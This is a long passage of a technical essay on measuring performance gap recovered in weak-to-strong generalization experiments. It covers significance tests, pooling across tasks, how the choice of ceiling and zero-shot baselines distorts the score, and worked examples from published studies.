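The claim that PGR exceeds λ can be tested without dividing by the gap, by checking whether the student's score S exceeds λC + (1 − λ)W, the score a fraction λ of the way from supervisor to ceiling. With independent errors, the difference S − λC − (1 − λ)W has variance σS² + λ²σC² + (1 − λ)²σW², which is the numerator of the earlier variance formula with λ in place of PGR. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives the test statistic. Setting λ to 0 tests whether the student beats its supervisor, and setting it to 1 tests whether it beats its ceiling.

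In the running example with 1,000 questions, the student is 3.0 standard errors above the score needed to recover a quarter of the gap, but only 1.3 above the score needed to recover 40%. The data therefore support a claim of "more than a quarter" but not "more than 40%". When the supervisor, student and ceiling score 70, 71 and 72, the student is only half a standard error above its supervisor, so the test does not reject even λ = 0, which means no recovery. Fieller's confidence set contains exactly the values of λ that this test, applied in both directions, would not reject.

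Hsieh and Lu (2020), in *The generalized inference on the ratio of mean differences*, simulated several tests of this kind for trials in which the standard drug's benefit is estimated from earlier studies. Each test was meant to approve an inadequate drug 2.5% of the time. When the standard drug's benefit was only two standard errors from zero, a test that divides by the estimated benefit approved inadequate drugs up to 3.7% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the version without division. When the benefit was four standard errors from zero, the two tests performed almost identically. Hsieh and Lu's own method, which works by simulation, also stayed close to 2.5% and detected adequate drugs more often than the others.

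The test without division still needs a positive gap. If W = 90%, S = 80% and C = 70%, the student beats 75%, the score three quarters of the way from supervisor to ceiling, even though it is worse than its supervisor. The gap can also be negative in medical trials, when the standard drug does worse than placebo. *A studentized permutation test for three-arm trials in the 'gold standard' design* (Mütze, Konietschke and colleagues, 2016) discusses a multiple sclerosis trial in which patients averaged 6.9 active brain lesions on the standard drug and 5.5 on placebo.

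Trial statisticians therefore often add a preliminary test, but Mielke and Munk report that they disagree about which one. Some require the standard drug to beat placebo, while others require only that the new drug does, because a new drug shouldn't be rejected for the old one's failure. *Testing non-inferiority of a new treatment in three-arm clinical trials* describes a stricter rule, in which the standard drug must beat placebo by more than the new drug is allowed to fall short of the standard drug.

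The choice matters in a depression trial that Mielke and Munk use as an example. After eight weeks, 26 of 88 patients on placebo had recovered, 31 of 84 on the standard drug and 43 of 86 on the new one. The ratio corresponding to PGR is about 2.8, but the standard drug's benefit of 7.35 points is only one standard error from zero. If the new drug has to keep 80% of that benefit, it passes the test that avoids division, at 2.1 standard errors, and it also beats placebo, at 2.8. But if the standard drug must beat placebo first, the trial fails before the main test.

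Requiring the ceiling to beat the supervisor seems the better choice for weak-to-strong experiments, because a share of the gap means little without evidence that the gap exists. If the ceiling fails that test, researchers can still report whether the student beat its supervisor.

Mielke and Munk also give a rule of thumb for dividing patients among the new drug, the standard drug and placebo, in the proportions 1 : λ : (1 − λ). For a test of whether a student recovers half the gap (λ = 1/2), this would mean twice as many student runs as supervisor runs or ceiling runs. The rule is only a rough guide here because it assumes independent groups, and a student depends on its supervisor.

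### Combining several tasks

Most papers report one PGR for a whole set of tasks, and the way they combine the results determines how much a small gap can distort that figure. If the gaps on three tasks are 30, 20 and 1 points, and the student's gains are 15, 10 and −4 points, the separate PGRs are 0.5, 0.5 and −4.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the PGRs | (0.5 + 0.5 − 4) / 3 | −1.0 |
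| Median of the PGRs | middle value of −4, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pooled ratio | (15 + 10 − 4) / (30 + 20 + 1) | 0.41 |

The mean makes the method look disastrous, although the student recovered half the gap on both tasks with a large gap. The mean is also unstable. If the ceiling on the third task were one point higher, the mean would rise from −1.0 to −0.33. If it were two points lower, the gap would be negative and the mean would be 1.67. The pooled ratio would stay between 0.40 and 0.43, and the median wouldn't change.

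The median, which Burns and colleagues used for their language tasks, is better for describing what happened on most tasks, but it doesn't show the third student's loss of 4 points and would still be 0.5 if that student had lost 40. The pooled ratio counts the loss in proportion to its size in points, so it is the better summary of how much was recovered overall.

Averaging PGR across tasks is fairly safe when the gaps are similar and well above zero. Otherwise, adding more tasks may not make the mean more reliable, because the PGR from a single task with a near-zero gap can outweigh all the others.

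Error bars should show the uncertainty of the statistic being plotted. In a chart of how students overfit to weak labels, Burns and colleagues plot median PGRs with the standard error of the mean. For the three PGRs above, that would put error bars of ±1.5 around a median of 0.5, mostly because of one task that has little influence on the median. The chart also combines many pairs of models on the same datasets, so the individual PGRs aren't independent. Resampling whole datasets and taking the median each time would give error bars that better reflect the median's uncertainty.

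### How later studies report uncertainty

EleutherAI's replication looked at how results varied across 25 datasets, with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B. The datasets were the 22 from the original study, with SciQ in two versions (with and without supporting text), and two more. Individual PGRs may be noisy, but PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that had a gap to recover. If students were equally likely to end up above or below their supervisors, the chance of this would be about one in two million, although the true chance is higher because some of the datasets are related.

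The comparisons between training methods were much less certain. In EleutherAI's tests, the confidence term from the original study did better than plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets. A paired t-test, which compares the average difference with its variation between datasets, gave p = 0.135, meaning that an average improvement at least this large would occur 13.5% of the time if the term had no real effect. A Wilcoxon test, which uses only the ranks of the differences, gave p = 0.079. EleutherAI calls this weak evidence.

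Counting only wins would give p = 0.013, which many researchers would call significant. The three tests probably disagree because the five losses were larger than most of the wins. Their disagreement shows how much the conclusion can depend on a few datasets with large differences. Choosing the most favourable test after seeing the results would be misleading.

None of EleutherAI's other changes helped consistently. The researchers had the student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and did this twice. They also tried two other training objectives, and used simple classifiers on the strong model's internal activity to replace or filter the weak labels. They suggest that plain weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. That is possible, but a modest improvement would be easy to miss with only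 21 datasets whose results vary widely.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, measured variation between seeds instead. They studied whether several weak supervisors together could train a better student than one could. They trained each student three times, and their plus-or-minus values are standard deviations over the three runs.

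One of their results on SciQ is very close to the running example. On a test of 1,000 questions, the supervisor, GPT2-Large, scored 0.717, the student 0.808 and the ceiling 0.898. They report a PGR of 0.503 ± 0.034. If the errors are independent, the variance formula gives a standard error of 0.083 from the choice of questions alone. The standard error would still be 0.037 if each better model correctly answered every question that the worse one did. The published ± 0.034 is correct for what it measures, but a reader who took it for the total uncertainty would be far too confident in the result.

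It also seems to leave out variation in the supervisor and ceiling. Cui and colleagues give a single score for each, and most of their PGR spreads are close to the student's spread divided by a fixed gap.

The second task was slot filling, in which a model picks out details such as times and names from a spoken request. With OPT-1.3B as the supervisor, the gap was 8.3 points and the student scored 0.660 ± 0.059, giving a PGR of −0.066 ± 0.715. Adding the confidence term raised the PGR to 0.367 ± 0.103, but with three runs of each method, that difference is only about one standard error.

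Cui and colleagues' best method on SciQ used five supervisors and reached a PGR of 0.828 ± 0.038, compared with 0.768 ± 0.035 for the next best. They report that it beat the next best method with every seed. The accuracies were 0.866 and 0.855, a difference of 11 questions in 1,000. Every run used the same test questions, so agreement between the seeds can't show whether the method would also win on a different set.

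## How the choice of ceiling changes the score

More test questions and seeds make C more precise, but C would still depend on how the researchers trained the ceiling. Burns and colleagues mean the ceiling to represent "everything the strong model knows" about a task, but they measure the model's performance after one training recipe, with a particular number of correct labels, learning rate and stopping rule.

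With W = 70% and S = 80%, PGR is 0.67 if C is 85%, 0.50 if C is 90% and 0.40 if C is 95%. Suppose careful training would bring the strong model to 95%, but the researchers only get it to 85%. They would report that the student recovered two thirds of the gap, when it recovered only two fifths. Their PGR is too high by a factor of 25/15, the true gap divided by the measured gap. An undertrained ceiling therefore makes a training method look better than it is, and a reader who sees only the PGR can't detect this unless the score goes above 1.

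Changing the ceiling does not change the ranking of two methods that share it, as long as the gap stays positive. But it makes less reliable any statement about shares, such as "recovered 80% of the gap", and any comparison between models, tasks or papers, since each of these has its own ceiling.

### How far a ceiling can fall short

Some published ceilings are clearly far below what the model can do. On GSM8K, a school maths dataset, Guo and Yang report ceilings of 7.4% for Llama2-13B and 12.6% for Llama3-8B. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model of the same size and family as Llama3-8B that Meta had trained further to follow instructions. It scored 74.8% on the same dataset. Llama3-8B's ability in school maths must be higher than 12.6%, although 74.8% would be an unfair target for a model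 trained on a few thousand problems, because Meta's training used far more data than GSM8K contains.

The form of the labels alone can change the ceiling a lot. Shi and colleagues' strong model reached 80.36% on GSM8K when they trained it on correct step-by-step solutions, but only 30.93% when they trained it on just the final answers. The supervisor also did much worse without written working, at 14.6%, and PGR fell from 7% to −6%.

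A ceiling can also be too low because its training settings suit the student. Students often need to stop training early, before they learn the supervisor's errors. The ceiling model trains on correct labels, which don't contain those errors, so the same short run could leave it undertrained. Burns and colleagues also kept GPT-4 out of their tuning as a safeguard, so the GPT-4 ceilings probably didn't get the best settings for them. On some datasets, larger models did worse than smaller ones even with correct labels. The larger models probably didn't know less, so the training recipe may have limited C.

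The right ceiling depends on which of two questions researchers want to answer. If they want to know how much the supervisor's errors lower the student's performance, the ceiling should be trained on the same number of examples as the student and differ only in its labels. If they want to know how much of the strong model's ability the student shows, they should make the ceiling as good as they can. The usual procedure gives a matched ceiling, but the phrase "everything the strong model knows" describes the best possible one, which can perform much better.

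### Two image models with one supervisor

Burns and colleagues ran a small experiment on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 categories. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The strong models were a ResNet-50 and a larger ViT-B/8, both pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. The strong models therefore hadn't seen the answers in pretraining.

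AlexNet labelled 40,000 images. The researchers left the strong models unchanged and trained only linear probes, which classify images by a weighted sum of a model's internal activity. For each model, they trained one probe on AlexNet's labels and another on correct labels, then tested both on another 10,000 images.

| Strong model | W | S | C | Gain (S − W) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 | 57.8% |
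| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 | 41.5% |

ViT-B/8 is the more accurate student but has the lower PGR. PGR measures how well each strong model did relative to what it could have learned from correct labels. AlexNet's mistakes lowered the ResNet-50 probe's accuracy by 3.0 points and the ViT-B/8 probe's by 10.7. ViT-B/8 has a low PGR mainly because its ceiling is so high, so someone who had only AlexNet's labels and wanted the best classifier should compare accuracies and choose ViT-B/8.

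Even the order of the two PGRs depends on the recipe for the ceiling. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), who introduced DINO in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trained their own linear probes on the same two kinds of model and reached 75.3% with ResNet-50 and 80.1% with ViT-B/8. With these accuracies as ceilings, the PGRs would be about 22% for ResNet-50 and 32% for ViT-B/8, reversing their order.

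Most of the difference probably comes from the amount of data. The standard ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million labelled images, roughly 32 times as many as Burns and colleagues gave their probes. Caron and colleagues also varied the training images with random crops and mirror images, and they warn that accuracy in this kind of test varies a lot with settings such as the learning rate. They tested on the full validation set, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a difference of 11.6 points for ResNet-50 is too large for that to matter much. The ceilings of Burns and colleagues are the right ones for measuring how much wrong labels reduce accuracy when training on 40,000 images, but they are a poor guide to what the models can do.

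How the student is trained matters just as much. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, repeated the ViT-B/8 experiment and averaged ten runs. Their ceiling was almost the same, at 74.49%, and their supervisor was slightly worse, at 54.90%. Their student reached 66.83% with plain training, which gives a PGR of about 61%, compared with 41.5% in the original. With the original supervisor and ceiling, that student accuracy would have given a PGR of 56%. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) also reports a ViT-B/8 student above 64.2%, after replacing the single probe with a mixture of 100 and changing the training objective.

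Jeon and colleagues searched for a good learning rate and training length in each experiment. If researchers tune the student this way but not the ceiling, PGR will rise even if their method has no special advantage with weak labels. A fair comparison requires the same amount of tuning for both models.

### When a method improves the ceiling too

Some methods make the strong model better at the task regardless of which labels it later trains on. Burns and colleagues used one in reward modelling, where plain training usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. In this method, which they call generative finetuning, the strong model first learns to predict the text of the conversations and all the candidate answers, with no information about which answers people preferred. The usual training follows.

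The extra stage improved the student, but it also improved models trained on the correct preferences. Keeping the old ceiling would therefore have inflated PGR by counting this shared improvement as a gain from weak supervision. The researchers gave the ceiling model the same extra stage, and PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points.

These invented numbers show what an unmoved ceiling would have done.

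| Models with the extra stage | W | S | C | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 61% | 70% | 0.10 |
| Student only | 60% | 63% | 70% | 0.30 |
| Student and ceiling | 60% | 63% | 72% | 0.25 |
| Supervisor, student and ceiling | 62% | 63% | 72% | 0.10 |

PGR would rise by 0.20 with the old ceiling and by 0.15 with the new one. The difference grows if the student starts close to the ceiling. A student that went from 69% to 71% would exceed the old ceiling, with a PGR of 1.1, but remain below the new one.

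Moving the ceiling removes only part of the problem. In the third row, the extra stage added two points to both the student and the ceiling, so the student is still nine points short. PGR rises anyway, because two points triple the student's original one-point gain but widen the original ten-point gap by only a fifth. At a PGR of 0.10, the student needs only a tenth of the ceiling's improvement to keep its score, and anything more raises it.

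Giving the supervisor the extra stage as well is a stricter test. If all three models gain two points, as in the last row, PGR doesn't change. (In a real experiment, a better supervisor would also produce better labels.) Burns and colleagues ran this version too, and PGR still improved, which is better evidence that the extra stage helps students go beyond their supervisors. But Burns and colleagues also point out that some of the candidate answers came from people or from stronger models, so the text may have taught the student things that a weak supervisor couldn't have provided.

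### Linear probes as reference points

Burns and colleagues also report a "60% of the gap" that looks like a PGR but has different reference points. On a subset of the language tasks, linear probes trained on the strong model with correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, and fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Fine-tuning the model on *weak* labels and then training a probe on it with correct labels gave 78%, which is (78 − 72) / (82 − 72) = 60% of the way from 72% to 82%.

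The 60% measures how much easier it became for a linear probe to find the correct answer in the model's internal activity after training on weak labels. Weak labels alone did not recover that 60%, because the zero of this scale is the strong model's own probe rather than a weak supervisor, and the 78% model used correct labels in its last step. Plain fine-tuning on weak labels did noticeably worse than 78%. The result suggests that the model's internal activity can improve more than its answers do.

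The ceiling also depends on which parts of the model the researchers train. With correct labels, the same strong models score 72% when only a linear probe is trained and 82% when the model is fine-tuned. If W is 62% and a student scores 70%, the student's PGR is 0.8 with the probe as the ceiling and 0.4 with the fine-tuned model. A probe is a fair ceiling for a student that is also a probe, as in the ImageNet experiment. But "80% of the gap" then means 80% of the gap between W and what a linear probe can read out of the model, which may be much less than what the model can do.

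Probes are popular because they take little compute, and Burns and colleagues found that they show broadly the same trends as fine-tuning. They are therefore useful for trying out methods, but PGR measured with probes is not interchangeable with PGR measured with fine-tuning.

### Scores above 1

In three of the four main experiments with Shi and colleagues' two-stage method (ACL 2025), students beat their ceilings, which gives PGRs above 1.

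In the first stage, the weak model answers each maths problem ten times, with written working. The researchers keep the problems on which it gives the same answer often enough, and train the strong model on those solutions. This removes many wrong answers, but also many of the hard problems. In the second stage, the newly trained strong model tries the discarded problems. The researchers add the ones it answers consistently to the training data, then train a fresh copy of the strong model on the full set.

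The table shows the best result in each experiment. MATH is a dataset of harder problems than those in GSM8K.

| Strong model and dataset | W | Plain S | Two-stage S | C | Plain PGR | Two-stage PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 74.80% | 75.20% | 81.50% | 80.36% | 7% | 121% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 23.8% | 27.2% | 35.2% | 33.2% | 36% | 121% |
| DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | 48.36% | 62.39% | 72.94% | 75.66% | 51% | 90% |
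| DeepSeek 67B, MATH | 11.4% | 16.8% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 66% | 127% |

The reference points are unusual because the supervisor had been extensively trained by its developer to answer questions and the ceiling model hadn't. W is the score of a ready-made chat model, Llama 3 8B Instruct or DeepSeek 7B Chat. C is the score of a strong model that had only been pretrained before the researchers trained it on correct solutions, about 7,000 for GSM8K and 6,000 for MATH. Llama 3 70B Instruct, which Meta had also trained to follow instructions, would have been a natural candidate for a best possible ceiling.

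Whether a score is above 1 depends only on whether S is above C, not on the choice of W. But W affects how far above 1 the score goes. On GSM8K, the Llama student beat its ceiling by 1.14 points, which added 20 points of PGR because the supervisor was only 5.56 points below the ceiling.

There are at least four possible reasons for the students' success, and more than one may be at work.

Chance is the easiest explanation to test. On MATH, the DeepSeek student got 109 of 500 questions right and its ceiling got 98. In all three cases where PGR is above 1, the student's lead is less than one standard error if the errors are independent. Each two-stage result is also the best of 13 to 16 combinations of filtering thresholds, while each ceiling has a single score. Because the scores are noisy, this favours the student.

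Shi and colleagues checked this by testing 13 of the DeepSeek students on the larger MATH test set of 5,000 questions. Seven had a PGR above 100% on the 500 questions, but only three did on the larger set. The student with a PGR of 127% fell to 107%, and the best score was 111%. They attribute the lower scores to the weak model doing worse on the larger set, but if W alone had changed, the 127% would have fallen only to 121%. The rest of the drop came from a lower S and a higher C. A change in W also can't explain why four students fell below their ceiling. Chance therefore accounts for a good part of the original scores. It may not account for all of them, since the best student still beat its ceiling by 1.18 points on 5,000 questions, or about 1.5 standard errors if the errors are independent.

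Better data is another possible reason. The student trained only on solutions that passed the filter, some of which the strong model had written itself, while the ceiling trained on the dataset's own solutions. In maths, a label includes the working as well as the answer, so a weak model's solution could be better training data than the dataset's, even though weak models make more mistakes. Filtering seems to help. When Shi and colleagues left out the second-stage filter in four GSM8K experiments, all four students scored below the ceiling, whereas the best filtered student in each experiment scored above it. This comparison favours filtering, because it sets one unfiltered run against the best of four filtered ones. Of the 16 filtered second-stage runs, ten beat the ceiling, one equalled it and five fell short.

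Results on yes-or-no tasks fit this explanation. With the same method on three such datasets, PGR never exceeded 66%. A yes-or-no label contains no working, so a weak supervisor can't improve on a correct label that way. But these experiments also used different models and a supervisor fine-tuned on the task, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A poorly tuned ceiling would produce the same scores, and the paper gives no evidence against this explanation. Shi and colleagues describe one training recipe, with two passes through the data and one learning rate, and report no search for a better ceiling. This also limits what the ten successful GSM8K runs can show, because all ten are scored against the same ceiling, and a weak one would raise many of them above 1 together.

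The remaining possibility is that some of the "correct" labels are wrong. Errors in the training solutions could lower the ceiling without affecting a student that never saw those solutions. Errors in the test answers are less likely to help the student, since a ceiling model trained on the same dataset might learn to reproduce them. The paper does not report checking the labels.

Its evidence therefore shows that chance inflated the scores and that filtering probably helped, but not whether students beat the ceiling because their data was better or because the ceiling was weak. Training two more ceilings would help separate these explanations. One would get as many tuning attempts as the student had. The other would be trained on only the strong model's own solutions that reach the correct answer. If students still beat both ceilings, the result would be much more surprising.

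Sometimes a score above 1 arises simply because the student also saw correct labels. *Vision Superalignment* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports image classifiers that do better with correct labels and a weak teacher's predictions than with correct labels alone. In one example, on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 categories, the teacher scored 66.85% and the strong model scored 80.43% after training on correct labels. With both the teacher's predictions and the correct labels, the strong model reached 80.98%, which would be a PGR of 1.04. With the teacher's predictions alone, it reached 74.67%, a PGR of 0.58. In all five pairs of different model types, the student beat the ceiling when it had both kinds of label and fell below it when it had only the teacher's, so the results show that a weak teacher can add something to correct labels but not that it can replace them.

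### When nobody can train a ceiling

On tasks that people can't judge, there are no correct labels to train a ceiling model on. How much researchers can still find out depends on whether they can get a few correct answers, for example by having experts work on each question for days.

If researchers can get enough correct answers for a test set, they can measure the supervisor's accuracy (W) and the student's (S), which shows whether the student beat its supervisor and by how much. They can also put limits on PGR. The ceiling can't be above 100%, so if W = 70% and S = 80%, PGR is at least 10/30, or 0.33, provided the ceiling is above W. If they can also spare a few correct answers to train or prompt the strong model, and it reaches 84%, the same model trained on a full set should do at least as well, which would make PGR at most 10/14, or 0.71.

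Burns and colleagues prompted strong models with five correctly answered examples on seven language tasks. For the largest models, this was competitive on many of the tasks with fine-tuning on correct labels. But they suspect that prompting benefits more than fine-tuning from similar questions in the pretraining text, so it might work less well on tasks that nobody has solved.

*Discrepancies are Virtue* also makes a more practical comparison, between the student and a strong model trained only on the few correct labels available. If that model does better than the student, there is no reason to use the weak labels, whatever the PGR.

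Without any correct answers to check against, W and S are also unknown. Researchers can still count how often the student and supervisor disagree. If the two disagree on 12% of the questions, their accuracies can't differ by more than 12 points, but either could be more accurate. Burns and colleagues suggest other signs, such as whether a student's answers are consistent with one another, and list estimating a student's errors without labels as an open problem.

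*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* gives conditions under which a student's disagreement with its supervisor does show that the student is better. It measures disagreement as misfit, a distance between the two models' predicted probabilities that can be computed without correct labels. The main theorem is about loss, a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes most, so it doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. The theorem assumes that some classifier from a permitted class, built on the strong model's internal activity, gets the task exactly right, and that the student fits the weak labels as closely as a mixture of such classifiers can. Under these assumptions, the student's loss is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit, apart from an error term that shrinks as the mixture includes more classifiers.

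In tests on four language datasets and two image datasets, students with more misfit did have lower loss. But the improvement was consistently smaller than the misfit, so the guarantee didn't hold. One likely reason is that even strong models trained on correct labels made errors, which breaks the theorem's first assumption. The improvement matched the misfit more closely when the researchers replaced the correct answers with the predictions of the best strong model trained on correct labels. That model is the ceiling, so this correction can't be made when there is no ceiling model, which is when it would be most useful.

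## Whether a positive score shows that weak supervision helped

When the ceiling is above the supervisor, a positive PGR means that the student did better than its supervisor. It doesn't show that the supervisor's labels improved the student, because the strong model may have been better than the supervisor before it was trained on them, and the formula doesn't include its performance at that point.

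A natural comparison is the zero-shot baseline, Z, which is the strong model's score when researchers only prompt it. Suppose that Z is 78% in the running example, where W = 70% and C = 90%. The strong model would then get a PGR of 0.4 without any training on the task. A student at 80% gets 0.5, although the weak labels added only two points to Z. A student at 76% gets 0.3, although training made the model two points worse.

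PGR can therefore be split into a part that the strong model already had and a part that training added or took away:

PGR = (Z − W) / (C − W) + (S − Z) / (C − W)

For the two students above, this gives 0.4 + 0.1 and 0.4 − 0.1. PGR can also fail to show a benefit. If Z were 60%, training that raised a student's accuracy by ten points, to 70%, would still give a PGR of 0.

Only the second term depends on the weak labels, and computing it requires Z, which many papers don't report. EleutherAI found positive PGRs on 21 datasets but doesn't describe a prompted baseline for its strong model, Llama 3 8B, so its results show that students beat their supervisors but not how much the weak labels contributed.

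### Prompting in the original experiments

Burns and colleagues compared some of their students with prompted models. On chess puzzles, students trained by much weaker supervisors sometimes scored below the same model zero-shot, so training had made them worse. The zero-shot baseline was strong because the models' pretraining text included games by players rated at least 1800. The researchers wrote each puzzle as a list of moves in the same format, so a model could continue it like a game without fine-tuning.

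Such a loss can have causes other than wrong labels. In another chess experiment, the researchers trained models on correct solutions to easy puzzles. On puzzles rated 2000 or higher, these models did about as well as the zero-shot models or slightly worse.

On the seven language tasks where the largest models did well with five correct examples in the prompt, smaller models did poorly, and zero-shot scores also rose sharply at the largest sizes. The largest students also had the highest PGRs on language tasks, often above 0.5, so the objection matters most for the best results. Part of the rise in PGR with model size may reflect a rise in Z.

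The researchers also tried prompting with five weakly labelled examples. For the largest students, this matched or beat plain fine-tuning on weak labels, although fine-tuning with the added confidence term usually did better still. If five weakly labelled examples work as well as a whole training set, the labels probably do little more than show the model which task to perform.

Burns and colleagues reply that similar questions in the pretraining text probably help prompting more than fine-tuning, so prompting might be worse at bringing out abilities that no human text demonstrates. They list this conjecture as something to test.

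Their ImageNet experiment is better evidence that weak labels can help, because nobody can prompt those image models to name a category. The two students' accuracy was above 60%, and almost all of it depended on AlexNet's labels, since a linear probe without labels could only guess among 1,000 categories.

### How much the baseline depends on the prompt

In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) used Llama2-70B as the strong model and three smaller models as supervisors. One supervisor, Gemma-2B, scored 25.17% on the school maths dataset GSM8K after fine-tuning on correct solutions. The ceiling was about 72%, judging by the PGRs they report. The table shows Llama2-70B's accuracy when they used it in different ways, with PGRs calculated from the accuracies.

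| Use of Llama2-70B | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, question only | 12.36% | −0.27 |
| Zero-shot, with a request to think step by step | 18.35% | −0.15 |
| Four of Gemma-2B's solutions in the prompt | 56.48% | 0.67 |
| Four better-chosen solutions in the prompt | 64.06% | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning on all of Gemma-2B's solutions | 29.04% | 0.08 |

The model scored more than ten points higher after fine-tuning on the weak solutions than with either zero-shot prompt, but 27 points lower than with the first four-example prompt. The zero-shot prompts clearly didn't bring out what the model could do, and Yang and colleagues left them out of their main results because the scores were so much lower. The four-example prompts also use weak supervision, since Gemma-2B wrote the solutions and some may be wrong. But four solutions can't teach a model much school maths, so they probably helped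 by showing it how to set out an answer.

Another of their comparisons comes closer to isolating the supervisor's contribution. They fine-tuned the strong model on its own solutions, generated with a four-example prompt, and then repeated this using only the solutions whose final answer matched the supervisor's. Accuracy rose from 58.61% to 59.21% with Gemma-2B as the supervisor, from 59.14% to 61.71% with Llama2-7B, and from 62.32% to 65.43% with Mistral-7B. With the Gemma-2B supervisor, the student's PGR is 0.73, but it would have been 0.71 without this filtering.

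Their results on the harder MATH dataset include a positive PGR for a student that scored below its zero-shot baseline. With Llama2-7B as the supervisor and plain fine-tuning, the published figures imply that W = 4.4%, S = 5.8% and C = 17.8%, a PGR of 0.10. The untrained strong model scored 7.2% when asked to think step by step, so the positive PGR isn't evidence that training helped. Nor is the student's lower score good evidence that training did harm, because the difference is seven problems out of 500, less than one standard error if the errors are independent.

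Yang and colleagues found that prompting a newer strong model, Llama3-70B, with examples brought out most of its ability on both datasets, and that fine-tuning added little or made it worse. They therefore moved to OlympicArena, a much harder set of problems. Prompting with four weak solutions scored 8.63% there, below the supervisor's 11.82%, while their best training method reached 15.65%. The training problems came without correct solutions, so they couldn't train a ceiling model or compute PGR, but they could still compare the student with both the supervisor and the prompted model.

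### Why Yang and colleagues preferred accuracy

Yang and colleagues use test accuracy for their main results and report PGR only in an appendix. They say that the variation in PGR between weak models gave no meaningful insight. Their PGRs cover only the first stage of their method, in which they fine-tuned the strong model on selected solutions. A second stage, which trained the model to prefer likely correct solutions to likely wrong ones, raised accuracy further in most cases. On GSM8K, the best first-stage students scored 60.12%, 63.76% and 68.39%, and their supervisors scored 25.17%, 33.81% and 59.51%. Student accuracy rose with supervisor accuracy, but PGR showed no clear trend, at about 0.75, 0.79 and 0.71.

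The contrast is sharper on MATH. The first-stage student scored 14.0% with Llama2-7B as the supervisor and 14.8% with Mistral-7B, but the PGRs were 0.72 and 0.29. Both students had the same ceiling, but Mistral-7B itself scored 13.6%, compared with 4.4% for Llama2-7B, so its student had less room to improve on it.

Accuracy is the better guide for choosing between these students. PGR does show, as accuracy alone does not, that the student supervised by Mistral-7B barely outperformed its supervisor. But changing the supervisor moves the zero point of the PGR scale, so a difference between two PGRs may come from the supervisors' own scores as well as from what the students learned.

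### Recent papers that report the untrained model

Two recent papers give enough figures to place the untrained strong model on the PGR scale. Uzunoğlu and colleagues averaged accuracy over five multiple-choice datasets, with the smallest model in each family as the supervisor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) averaged results over 180 training runs, across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. In the table, the first three students trained on randomly selected weak labels, and those in the last row trained with the added confidence term.

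| Strong model | W | Before training | S | C | PGR before training | PGR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| OLMo2-7B | 43.1% | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Average in *Great Models Think Alike* | 79.2% | 75.1% | 82.5% | 86.3% | −0.58 | 0.46 |

Weak labels raised OLMo2-13B's accuracy by only 0.9 points over the untrained model, but its PGR of 0.83 would look like a success. The high starting point also makes differences between methods look small. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' own method trains a small classifier to judge from the supervisor's internal activity which of its labels are probably correct, and keeps only those. This method brought OLMo2-13B to 80.9% accuracy. The gain over the untrained model rose from 0.9 to 7.1 points, while PGR rose only from 0.83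 to 0.99.

These supervisors, unlike those of Burns and colleagues, had no training on the task, which lowers W and makes the untrained strong model look better. But this explains only a small part of the result. The supervisor for OLMo2-13B reached 49.6% when trained on correct labels, and using that figure as W would still give the untrained OLMo2-13B a PGR of 0.77.

In the last row, the supervisors had trained on the task and were better than the untrained strong models. Training on their labels raised the students by 7.4 points, about two thirds of the 11.2 points that correct labels added, so a PGR of 0.46 understates the improvement. Some of this gain may come from learning the form of the task, which the students could learn even from poor labels. Baselines can also depend heavily on the set-up. In an extreme case, all of Uzunoğlu and colleagues' untrained models scored 0.0% on chess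 puzzles, whereas Burns and colleagues found the zero-shot baseline for chess hard to beat.

Researchers can also put the prompted model on the PGR scale as if it were another student. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, did this with a carefully optimised prompt, next to four training methods from earlier work. The comparison is useful because some methods rely heavily on what the strong model can already do. One method that their AI agents developed used the strong model's zero-shot predictions. It worked on maths but failed on code, where those predictions were much weaker. (High scores can also come from shortcuts in a dataset, which need neither good labels nor a capable strong model.)

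Other work replaces PGR with the gain over the strong model alone. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticises a strong model's answers, and the strong model then revises them. On problems from the AIME, a competition for school students, the weak model alone scored 40.00% and the strong model alone scored 71.67%. With the weak critic, the strong model scored 75.00%, a gain of 3.33 points. This gain is the relevant figure because the strong model already scored far higher than its critic.

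### The case for the supervisor as the zero point

The supervisor's score is a sensible zero point for asking whether a student can outperform its supervisor. In the running example with Z = 78%, the student lost two points in training, ending at 76%, but still scores six points higher than its supervisor. Outperforming the supervisor matters to people who can't do a task well themselves, whatever the model could do before training. *Reasoning Gap Recovered*, a version of PGR in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), also uses the weak supervisor's score as its zero point.

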